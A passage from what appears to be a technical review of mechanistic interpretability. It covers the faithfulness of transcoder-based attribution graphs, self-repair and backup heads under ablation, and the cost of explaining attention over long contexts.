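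Compounding can explain most of that difference. If a share $q$ of each node's input is explained, roughly $q^n$ of the influence remains explained after a trace of $n$ steps. In another pair of example graphs, for an analogy about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer one. With explained shares of 0.80 and 0.78, these lengths give $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the measured replacement scores. The lengths and scores come from different prompts, so the close match is partly luck, but the calculation shows how most of the influence along a long path can go unexplained even when most of the input at each step is explained.

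Better coverage at each step helps a lot. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a completeness score of 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. Both models are small, however, and these scores also depend on how many features are active and which prompts the researchers choose.

Even on a short prompt, a graph can have millions of edges before pruning. Pruning lowers the scores again, because Ameisen and colleagues count whatever they remove as error. On a prompt that asks for the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group", the trade-off was as follows:

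| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph with a quarter as many nodes leaves 30% of the input to the important nodes unexplained, up from 13%. At a completeness of 0.70, a three-step trace keeps only about a third of its influence.

Circuits built from sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In one case that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews, the circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21. A score of 1 would mean the circuit alone does as well as the full model. When the researchers removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the model broke down.

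### How the copy and the original react to a change

The corrected copy agrees with the original by construction on the prompt it was corrected for. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and becomes less accurate away from that point. To test the copy's mechanistic faithfulness, they had to make the same change in both models and compare the results.

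They disturbed the residual stream at a single token position, using random directions, directions to which particular features respond, and the effects of changing an earlier feature. They kept attention fixed in both models. At each later layer, they subtracted the undisturbed activations from the disturbed ones to get the net effect in each model. They compared the two effects mainly by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

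One layer after the change, the similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The appendix gives a range of 0.6 to 0.8 for the similarity, depending on the layer and the kind of change. Agreement then fell from layer to layer, with the direction of the effect drifting gradually, while its size could become very wrong. Larger transcoders did worse on size than smaller ones. Per-layer transcoders did about as well on direction, but their errors in size grew slightly faster.

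Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation factors explain much of the error in size. In the original model, a disturbance that makes the stream larger also increases the factor that the next layer divides by, which dampens the disturbance. The copy lacks this dampening because its factor stays the same. The error nodes probably contribute too, because they are constants and the computation they represent cannot react to the disturbance. Each further layer adds more of this frozen computation.

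These measurements come from the 18-layer model and cannot be assumed to hold for one with 90 layers. They do suggest that an attribution graph is more reliable a few layers after a feature than many layers after it.

Many interventions confirmed the graphs, including the swap from Texas to California in the Dallas example, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that these tests are coarse. The tests usually change a whole group of features at once, at whichever layer produces the largest effect, and check whether other groups go up or down. A graph makes much finer predictions about how much any one feature at any layer should change any other. They conclude that their circuits may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

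An addition problem shows how a coarse test can succeed while a finer prediction fails. Haiku answers 95 to "36+59=". When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. That fits a graph in which one pathway computes the last digit and another the rough size, because 9 plus 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

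In a more systematic test over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in each graph in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs distinguish strong influences from weak ones fairly well, although part of that agreement is automatic, as in the Dallas tests.

Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways the remaining predictions can fail. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm an effect the graph predicts, or a chain of several steps may exist only in the copy. Their success rate of about a quarter of prompts reflects all of the method's weaknesses, so it does not show how much of the failure comes from compounding errors.

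### Shorter graphs and skipped steps

The main advantage of cross-layer features is that they reduce the number of steps over which errors can compound. In many models, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so information that stays the same size matters less and less. To keep it usable, the model has to amplify it repeatedly. A per-layer transcoder represents each round of amplification as a separate feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph reduced these to features in layer 1 that write to many later layers.

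The shorter cross-layer graph is easier to read, and one missing feature is less likely to break the chain. But it omits an interaction that appears in the per-layer graph, where Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other. If the original model works that way, the shorter explanation is wrong about the steps.

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a toy network whose computation is known. It takes four true-or-false inputs and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Four neurons in the first layer compute the XORs, and one neuron in the second layer checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Its first-layer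 features formed a lookup table from the inputs directly to the final answer. A per-layer transcoder recovered both steps.

The shortcut results from the sparsity penalty in the training objective. Activating another feature in a later layer adds to the penalty, while having an already active feature write to more layers adds little. Because the penalty uses the length of the joined decoder vector, writing equally strongly to $N$ layers multiplies that length by only $\sqrt{N}$. One feature writing to nine layers therefore adds about as much penalty as three features each writing to one layer, and the tanh reduces the difference further. The transcoder lowers its penalty by moving computation into early features, whether or not the original model does that computation early.

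Lange and colleagues found signs of the same thing in real models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while a per-layer transcoder spread its active features evenly across layers. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the output came from features in the first two layers when they used cross-layer transcoders, but the contribution built up steadily with depth when they used per-layer ones.

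The difference between cross-layer and per-layer graphs can change the conclusion about how a model produces an answer. Gemma 2 2B completes a phrase from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". In the cross-layer graph, the answer seems to come straight from the licence's wording, as if the model had memorised it. The per-layer graph also contains general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of the 20 control prompts, and suppressing them made the model prefer "selling" to "sell".

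This supports the per-layer account, because the features affect the output and have uses outside the licence. It does not settle the matter, because nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma. Lange and colleagues accept that the model may use a lookup table here and that the intermediate step may be an artefact of the per-layer transcoder. Their toy network has only 16 possible inputs, and a complete lookup table for natural language would be far harder to build. The result still shows that a perfect reconstruction and a short graph are not enough to establish that a model takes few steps.

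One possible fix is to penalise each decoder separately, so that a feature writing to nine layers incurs the same penalty as nine features writing to one layer each. A reader who had tried a version of this on Alibaba's Qwen 3 reported little change in how the active features were spread across layers. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next five layers, for example, which would also take less compute to train but would lengthen the graphs again.

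### A check against a known mechanism

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, tests the method on a real model, GPT-2 Small, using a task whose circuit was already partly known. The model should complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier ones.

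Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, and the resulting copy reached 59% token accuracy. The team then drew a graph for the 1711 sentence and tested the graph's most influential features on about 100 starting years. The method found relevant features without the careful experiments the original study needed. Several were active just before large numbers in ordinary text, and one responded to a date in Roman numerals.

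The details matched less well. The top feature for the answer "18" promoted years above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. One influential feature promoted small numbers, the reverse of what the task requires. These features look more like special cases than the general comparison in the earlier study.

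Some of the mismatch may come from Goodfire's set-up. The team looked at each feature's effect in isolation and chose its features from a single prompt, while the earlier study combined many prompts. Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing interpretability tools and results, reports that several groups have rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings. Goodfire's test does not establish whether the narrow features exist in GPT-2 or only in the transcoder.

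### Copies that also match the mechanism

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can add special cases to the computation it copies. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in its input separately, and a transcoder normally learns the same rule. Olah then made one input, with ones in its first three positions and zeros elsewhere, appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised this input and produced the whole answer by itself. This feature lowers the sparsity penalty, because one feature is active instead of three, but it corresponds to nothing in the original network.

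Comparing the two networks' Jacobians reveals the problem, which comparing their outputs on that input would not. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each input changed very slightly. In the original network, each output depends only on its own input, so only the diagonal of the table is nonzero. With the memorising feature, each of the three outputs depends on all three inputs. When Olah penalised the difference between the two Jacobians during training, the extra feature disappeared. Olah presents the work as very preliminary and does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where overlapping features would blur the Jacobian.

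A different remedy is to change the parts from which the copy is built. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replace an MLP with

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x .$$

Each term has a switch, $\phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)$, that is off for most inputs, and a matrix $U_t V_t$ that acts on the stream when the switch is on. The matrix can apply one operation to many inputs, whereas a transcoder feature can only add more or less of one fixed vector. A transcoder may therefore need separate features for "6 + 9 ends in 5" and "7 + 8 ends in 5".

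On Haiku's middle layer, the smallest of these mixtures had a lower error than transcoders with the same number of active parts and 1,024 times as much training computation. On the 18-layer model, the mixtures' Jacobians were also closer to the original's. The transcoders' Jacobians seemed to get worse as the transcoders grew, which fits the earlier finding that larger transcoders responded less faithfully to disturbances. These results are preliminary and cover single layers, so they do not show how much the mixtures would improve a full copy. Some of the new parts are also hard to interpret, and including them makes the graphs more unwieldy.

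Lower error in each layer may not be the right goal. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built a copy of Gemma 3 4B from the model's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones in each layer and passing their combined output through a trained linear map. Without the map, the copy was poor, as Ameisen and colleagues had found for neurons. Adding the map brought the copy's output probabilities closer to the original's than those of a copy made from transcoders, although its layer-by-layer reconstruction error was still much higher than the transcoder copy's. The same pattern appeared in other models. Evidently some errors lie in directions that later layers hardly use, so reducing them improves the reconstruction but not the prediction.

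In that study, the similarity between a transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3 in one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Features that closely copied a single neuron accounted for essentially all of that similarity, and the remaining features alone reached about 0.05. This test is stricter than the one in which Ameisen and colleagues found a similarity of 0.8, probably because it covers the MLP alone, without the residual stream that carries any disturbance forward in both models. Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined two cross-layer transcoders and found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. They take this as early evidence that the cross-layer connections do not reflect the original computation.

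Transcoders did better than neurons on some measures. Google's Gemma Scope transcoders gave graphs with higher replacement scores at the usual number of active features, and transcoders were much better at picking out specific two-word phrases. The comparison covers only very small changes to the input, in models of up to 27 billion parameters.

### Errors in a proof

Knowing the average error may be enough for exploring a model, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to turn explanations of a model into mathematical proofs that it reaches at least a certain accuracy. They used 151 very small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers.

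The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy, but four places with 64 possible numbers each give about 17 million inputs, and each further place multiplies the count by 64. A compact proof uses the mechanism to cover many inputs at once. If the weights show that the model always attends most to the largest number and copies it, the proof does not have to check every combination. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful understanding led to tighter bounds.

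Noise was the main obstacle for Gross and colleagues, who worked with models that had a single layer of attention. The weights follow the clean mechanism only approximately, and the remainder has no structure that a short proof could use. The proof must therefore allow for the largest error that a remainder of that size could cause. Attention scores alone depend on a product of four matrices. If four numbers are multiplied and each may be 5% too high, the product may be about 22% too high. Compounded errors like this lower the accuracy that the proof can guarantee. In practice, many of them would cancel, but proving that they do requires examining the noise in detail, which makes the proof longer again.

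## How later layers compensate for damage to earlier ones

The usual way to test whether a component matters is to remove it and measure how much the output changes. This test can make an important component look unimportant, because the rest of the model often behaves differently once the component is gone. Later layers read a residual stream that lacks the component's output, and their own outputs may change in ways that partly restore the answer, which researchers call self-repair.

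### Direct, indirect and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) describes the problem using three quantities from causal analysis. The total effect of removing a component is the change in the output when all later components are recomputed. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its value from the original run, so it reflects only the removed component's own contribution to the final scores. The indirect effect is the change that comes through the later components.

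Suppose a head adds 4 units to the score of the right answer. A researcher removes it, and later components then contribute 3 units more than they did before. With the final normalisation held fixed, the contributions simply add up:

$$\underbrace{-1}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-4}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{3}_{\text{indirect}} .$$

The removal test measures an effect of 1, a quarter of what the head contributed.

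Suppose a head adds 4 units to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 1 because later layers make up the other 3. This can happen in two ways. A later head that used to add nothing may now add 3, so the score falls from 4 to 3 and the model has a backup. Or a later component may have been subtracting 3 in response to the head's 4, and stops when the head is removed, so the score falls from 1 to 0. McGrath and colleagues call this kind of subtraction erasure. With erasure, unlike with a backup, the measured effect of 1 is a fair measure of what the head achieved in the intact model, because the model has no second route to the answer.

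### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found backup heads while studying indirect object identification, the task of completing prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit GPT-2 Small uses for this task has 26 attention heads, including three "name movers" that attend to "Mary" from the last position and copy it to the output. When they replaced the outputs of all three with averages taken from similar sentences about other people, the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%. Eight other heads had taken over the copying. In the intact model, four of these had behaved much like name movers, while the rest had copied both names or favoured "John".

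The same circuit contains heads that lower the score of the name they attend to. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that these heads attend to "Mary" because of the signal that the name movers have already written. With that signal replaced, the heads attended about equally to both names. Removing the name movers therefore weakens this suppression as well as activating backup heads.

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues then found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one layer's attention output at a time with its output on other prompts. In their examples, one later attention layer increased its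 contribution, which they named the Hydra effect. Later MLP layers that had been lowering the top answer's score also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in that score.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from models running on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They found self-repair in all the model families they tried, but it was incomplete on average. It also varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

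Some of the repair came from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If $S$ is the factor before the removal and $S'$ the factor after it, a head in the last layer with no later components to respond changes the score by

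$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct} .$$

For example, if the score is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough because it covers only the 2% of tokens on which each head mattered most, and because they limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%.

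Much of the remaining repair came from a few neurons that had been erasing the head's contribution. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the most responsive neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons differed between prompts, however. In a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens tested, so a list of the neurons that respond on one prompt may be of little use for another.

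Self-repair may harm circuit discovery less than these numbers suggest. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit only requires knowing which components matter, and that a few usually matter far more than the rest. Those few will still stand out even if self-repair halves their measured effects. Errors will mostly involve components of borderline importance, or narrow tasks on which repair is nearly complete.

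### What removing one part at a time misses

In a standard example of the problem with backups from the philosophy of causation, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and either rock would be enough to break it. If both hit at once, removing either throw changes nothing, so a test that removes one at a time finds no cause. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's matters only when hers is missing. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls the first case overdetermination and the second preemption, and classes backup heads as preemption. At the time, nobody had demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of parallel components usually add up, so removing any one component still has some effect.

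Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much single removals miss in the "Mary and John" circuit. Removing the three name movers reduced the margin of 2.57 by 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. They also proved that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation and gradient as an irrelevant head, and the same lack of effect when removed, so no score computed from those quantities can tell the two apart.

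The method measures the effect of removing each head, once with the name mover heads in place and once without them, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking places a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best attribution method that used only the intact model. Adding the heads found by the ranking to an incomplete circuit roughly halved a measure of what was missing, from 0.47 to 0.24.

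If the researcher knows which components to remove first, the number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of heads. Otherwise, the researcher has to search through combinations of heads. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. GPT-3 has 9,216 heads, which form about 42 million pairs and 130 billion triples.

Wang and colleagues had already run into this when they checked their circuit for completeness. A complete circuit should behave like the full model when the same heads are removed from both, whichever heads those are. They could not test every subset, so they tested a sample. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads revealed no serious gap. But when they built subsets one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible, they found some whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 87% of the original margin.

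Larger models also show signs of such compensation. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the "Aunt Sally" experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku with the attention patterns of all the other heads frozen, they had to alter fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later one starts, but they left a closer study for future work. If they are right, more than half of the heads they altered in the first experiment needed altering only because later heads compensated for changes to earlier ones.

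### Whether deeper models compensate more

A component can affect only what comes after it, so the more layers follow a damaged component, the more could respond to the damage. GPT-2 Small's name movers are in the tenth and eleventh of its 12 layers, which leaves at most two later attention layers. Damage to layer 10 of a 93-layer model leaves 83 layers that could respond. In the Chinchilla experiments, removing a very late layer had mostly a direct effect because few layers were left to respond.

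Models may not use all of that room, and nobody appears to have measured self-repair while varying depth alone. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) came closest in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, which compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. Using the "Mary and John" task, they removed enough name-copying heads from each model to cause similar direct damage, measured in logits (the model's raw scores). The table sorts their results by number of layers. A negative loss means the margin grew.

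| Model | Layers | Direct damage | Loss at the output | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The deeper models restored less, even though they had more layers in which to compensate. They are also mostly the larger models, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of depth from that of size. It also covers only one task, with sentences built from templates.

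Erasure is part of the explanation. In the four smaller models, the preference for "Mary" is stronger in the middle layers than in the final answer, because later heads subtract some of it. They subtract about 1.1 logits in the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model, so the larger model has less subtraction to undo when the name-copying heads are removed.

The 12B model still has heads that compensate for damage. When Gupta and colleagues held the main responding heads at their original outputs, the loss grew by about 0.30 logits, even though the net response of all the remaining heads was 0.07. It took one head to account for 90% of the positive response in the 1B model and 34 in the 12B model. A removal test on the larger model therefore comes closer to measuring a component's direct effect, but describing the model's response involves many more heads.

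### How much of it is an artefact

An ablation can put a model into a state that no text would produce, and training did not prepare the model to behave sensibly there. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes "hidden pathways", parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs but influence behaviour under an intervention. Self-repair might be only an artefact of such unnatural states. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves, but after finding the effect of normalisation they thought many cases might be uninteresting side effects.

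The choice of ablation can mislead. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied neurons whose activation differs between true and false statements. Suppose such a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. The midpoint, 2, carries no information about truth. Setting the neuron to zero reverses the signal on the true statement, at twice its natural strength, instead of removing it. On the false statement, it doubles the existing signal. The same ablation can therefore have a different effect on each prompt, which may account for some of the noise in earlier results.

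Ahmad and colleagues instead set the signal to chosen strengths $\lambda$, where 1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is full reversal. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A backup that switches on only after a failure would contribute nothing until the signal was nearly gone. What they found was close to a straight line,

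$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda ,$$

and lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well. Of 81 candidate components, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and in 52 of those it was negative. These 52 are counterweights, which push against the signal in every ordinary run and push less as it weakens. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response where they checked it.

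On this account, most self-repair is the second case in the arithmetic above, where a subtraction that was already happening stops. Counterweights may be less dominant elsewhere, because the evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the candidates because their weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood. They also tested ten heads in the "Mary and John" circuit. Seven followed the line, and all seven were counterweights, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that backups do nothing until a name mover fails.

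Layers also counteract one another when nobody intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what adjacent layers write to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. This pattern is absent in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the original backup heads, but it shows that layers can compensate for one another as part of a model's normal operation.

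There is also evidence that the response depends on what was removed, not only on the size of the disturbance. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name movers. Removing the 16 closest matches did not reveal the backups, which then ranked slightly below other heads on average. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for a vision model, using disturbances that were the same size as those from removing a block but unrelated to what the block computed.

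Some of the measured repair is therefore an artefact, especially after zero ablation, but not all of it is. An explanation of an ordinary run has to include the counterweights, because they are active then. It can leave out a dormant backup, but it will then fail to predict what happens when someone removes the component that the backup replaces.

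## How a longer context adds attention to be explained

Most circuits described so far come from prompts of one or two sentences. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) observes that many interpretability studies explicitly leave texts longer than 100 tokens to future work, although current models accept a million.

### Pairs, routes and steps

In a text of $T$ tokens, each position can attend to itself and to every earlier position. Each head therefore computes a score for

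$$1 + 2 + \cdots + T = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

pairs of positions. Each pair consists of a query, the position that attends, and a key, the position it might attend to. The ten tokens of the Dallas prompt make 55 pairs, 1,000 tokens make 500,500, and a million make about $5 \times 10^{11}$. Ten times as much text means about a hundred times as many pairs, so this growth is quadratic, not exponential. It still fills computers quickly. Rosser and colleagues calculate that one head's attention pattern over 100,000 tokens takes up 20 gigabytes. For the 272 heads of Google's Gemma 3 4B, that comes to about 5.4 terabytes, somewhat more than the 3.84 they give.

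Information can also travel in several steps. Suppose it has to move forward by $d$ positions in exactly $k$ attention steps, one per layer, and that a step may also stay in place. The number of possible routes is then

$$\binom{d+k-1}{k-1} .$$

With two steps, the only choice is where to stop in between, which gives $d+1$ routes. More steps give many more:

| Distance in tokens | Routes with 3 steps | Routes with 10 steps |
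|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 92,378 |
| 100 | 5,151 | $4.3 \times 10^{12}$ |
| 1,000 | 501,501 | $2.9 \times 10^{21}$ |

For a fixed number of steps $k$, the number of routes grows roughly as $d^{\,k-1}$, which is polynomial in the distance $d$. Adding a step multiplies the number of routes by $(d+k)/k$, so at a distance of 1,000 a fourth step multiplies it by 334. As long as the steps are few compared with the tokens, this resembles exponential growth in the number of steps. If each step can also go through any of 12 heads, the count gains a factor of $12^k$, which is the exponential growth with depth described earlier. A longer text increases the number of routes, but the exponential growth comes from the number of steps, and a forward pass has at most one attention step per layer.

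### What frozen attention hides

Attribution graphs avoid much of this complexity by freezing the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues report that this makes their graphs essentially useless for many prompts, because the important part of the computation is choosing where to attend. For example, the "Aunt Sally" graph showed what the model copied but not why.

The same thing happens when Claude 3.5 Haiku gets a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answers B, and the graph traces this answer to the letter "B" in the list and to a feature active on the tokens after it. A model that always picked the second option could produce a similar graph. The graph leaves out the knowledge that 1945 is right because that knowledge affected the answer by determining where the heads attended. Ameisen and colleagues had to search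 by hand to find three features that were active on correct options, and interventions showed that these features were crucial.

### Expanding a score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues developed QK attributions to fill this gap. Before the softmax, a head's score for query position $i$ and key position $j$ is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$. A sparse autoencoder can describe each stream as a sum of features, plus a constant bias and an error. Write $f_a(i)$ for the strength of feature $a$ at position $i$ and $v_a$ for its direction. Multiplying out the sums gives

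$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; v_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_b \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error} .$$

Each term pairs a feature at the query with a feature at the key. A large positive term means the pair made the head attend more strongly, and a negative term means it reduced attention. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the same expansion to separate the role of the weights, which fix in advance how well any two features match in a given head, from that of the text, which determines which features are active and how strongly.

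The number of terms is the drawback. If about 100 features are active at each position, roughly as in the 18-layer model's transcoder, a single score contains 10,000 feature pairs. For 1,000 tokens and a model with 144 heads, such as GPT-2 Small, the total is

$$500{,}500 \times 144 \times 10{,}000 \approx 7 \times 10^{11} .$$

It would be about $7 \times 10^{17}$ for a million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues warned of this "quadratic explosion in complexity" before the method existed.

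Researchers look at very few of these terms. Kamath and colleagues start from an edge in the attribution graph, find the heads that carry most of it, and sort the terms in those heads' scores by size. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the largest terms showed that the heads combined a general preference for names with a more specific match for names of aunts and uncles. When they changed the name to "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended the prompt with "Aunt Mary", two matches appeared. "Mary" at the query matched a feature for "the token after Mary" at the key, and features for an aunt's or uncle's name matched each other. Kamath and colleagues call even this a dramatic oversimplification, since several other kinds of match contributed.

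On the World War II question, "correct answer" features at the key matched features at the query that represent being about to answer a multiple-choice question. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features at option B and injected them at A or C, the model's answer changed accordingly. They could not determine how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

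Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when the prompt has "red" instead. Kamath and colleagues found "concordance heads", which attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and "discordance heads", which do so when they clash. Pairing yellow with banana raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, and pairing red with banana does the reverse. Surprisingly, they found no clear evidence that the model recalls that bananas are yellow and then compares this with the colour in the question.

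A graph with frozen attention could not have revealed this mechanism, because the two versions of the question differed in which heads attended. In both versions, the features leading to the verdict received strong input from fairly similar features on "banana", and those inputs did not explain why the verdicts differed.

To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues weakened a yellow feature and strengthened a red one, only in these heads' query input. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling a single head's output could also change the answer, although going from "No" to "Yes" took a stronger intervention. The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", again without clear signs that the model had first worked out the sum.

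### From one example to a rule

QK attributions explain one attention score at a time, so they can miss what a head does in general. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a head in Haiku that attends from the second part of a year to the first, for example from "776" to "1" in 1776. On individual examples, the attributions matched "1" with the three digits after it, which suggested that the head handled every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried each year in turn, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown.

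The same head does two other things that seem unrelated. It joins the pieces of long words, and it attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of line length. The head from the multiple-choice question turned out to be more general than first described. None of the texts on which it was most active contained a multiple-choice question. It seems to help the model repeat something from earlier in the text, such as the right label for a sentiment or the next speaker in a dialogue, by finding whatever is about to be mentioned. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single behaviour but do not yet have a description precise enough to test.

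A single head may also be the wrong unit to analyse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that models have attention superposition, in which several heads share one behaviour and each head's QK circuit shows only part of it. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) addresses this by replacing an attention layer with thousands of simpler heads, few of which are active at once. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for matching query and key features without first training a sparse autoencoder. Both approaches could reduce the number of pairs to read, but neither changes how many positions a head can attend to.

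### Competition between positions

A score does not determine how much attention a position receives. The softmax turns the scores into shares:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}} .$$

Suppose one position has a score of 5 and 99 others have a score of 0. The first position receives 60% of the attention. If the text is longer and 999 others have a score of 0, its share falls to 13%. If one of the 99 others in the shorter text had a score of 6 instead, the first position's share would fall to 23%. The feature pairs that produce the score of 5 are the same in all three cases.

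To explain why a head attended to one position, researchers therefore also need to know why it did not attend to the others, and a longer text has more positions to account for. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, including the negative terms, but they have no automatic way to find which terms suppressed attention to an important competing position. They also left open how position itself affects attention. For example, if a text mentions several aunts, the head should presumably attend most to the latest one.

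Adding the same amount to every score leaves the shares unchanged. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) uses this fact to measure how much an earlier component affects a head's attention. It calculates how much the component's contribution to the score varies between positions, so a component that adds 3 at every position has a measured effect of zero. The method traces credit back to the input tokens from a single forward pass. On GPT-2 Small, it gave the most credit to the correct name in 97 of 100 prompts of the "Mary and John" type, though few positions compete for attention in prompts that short.

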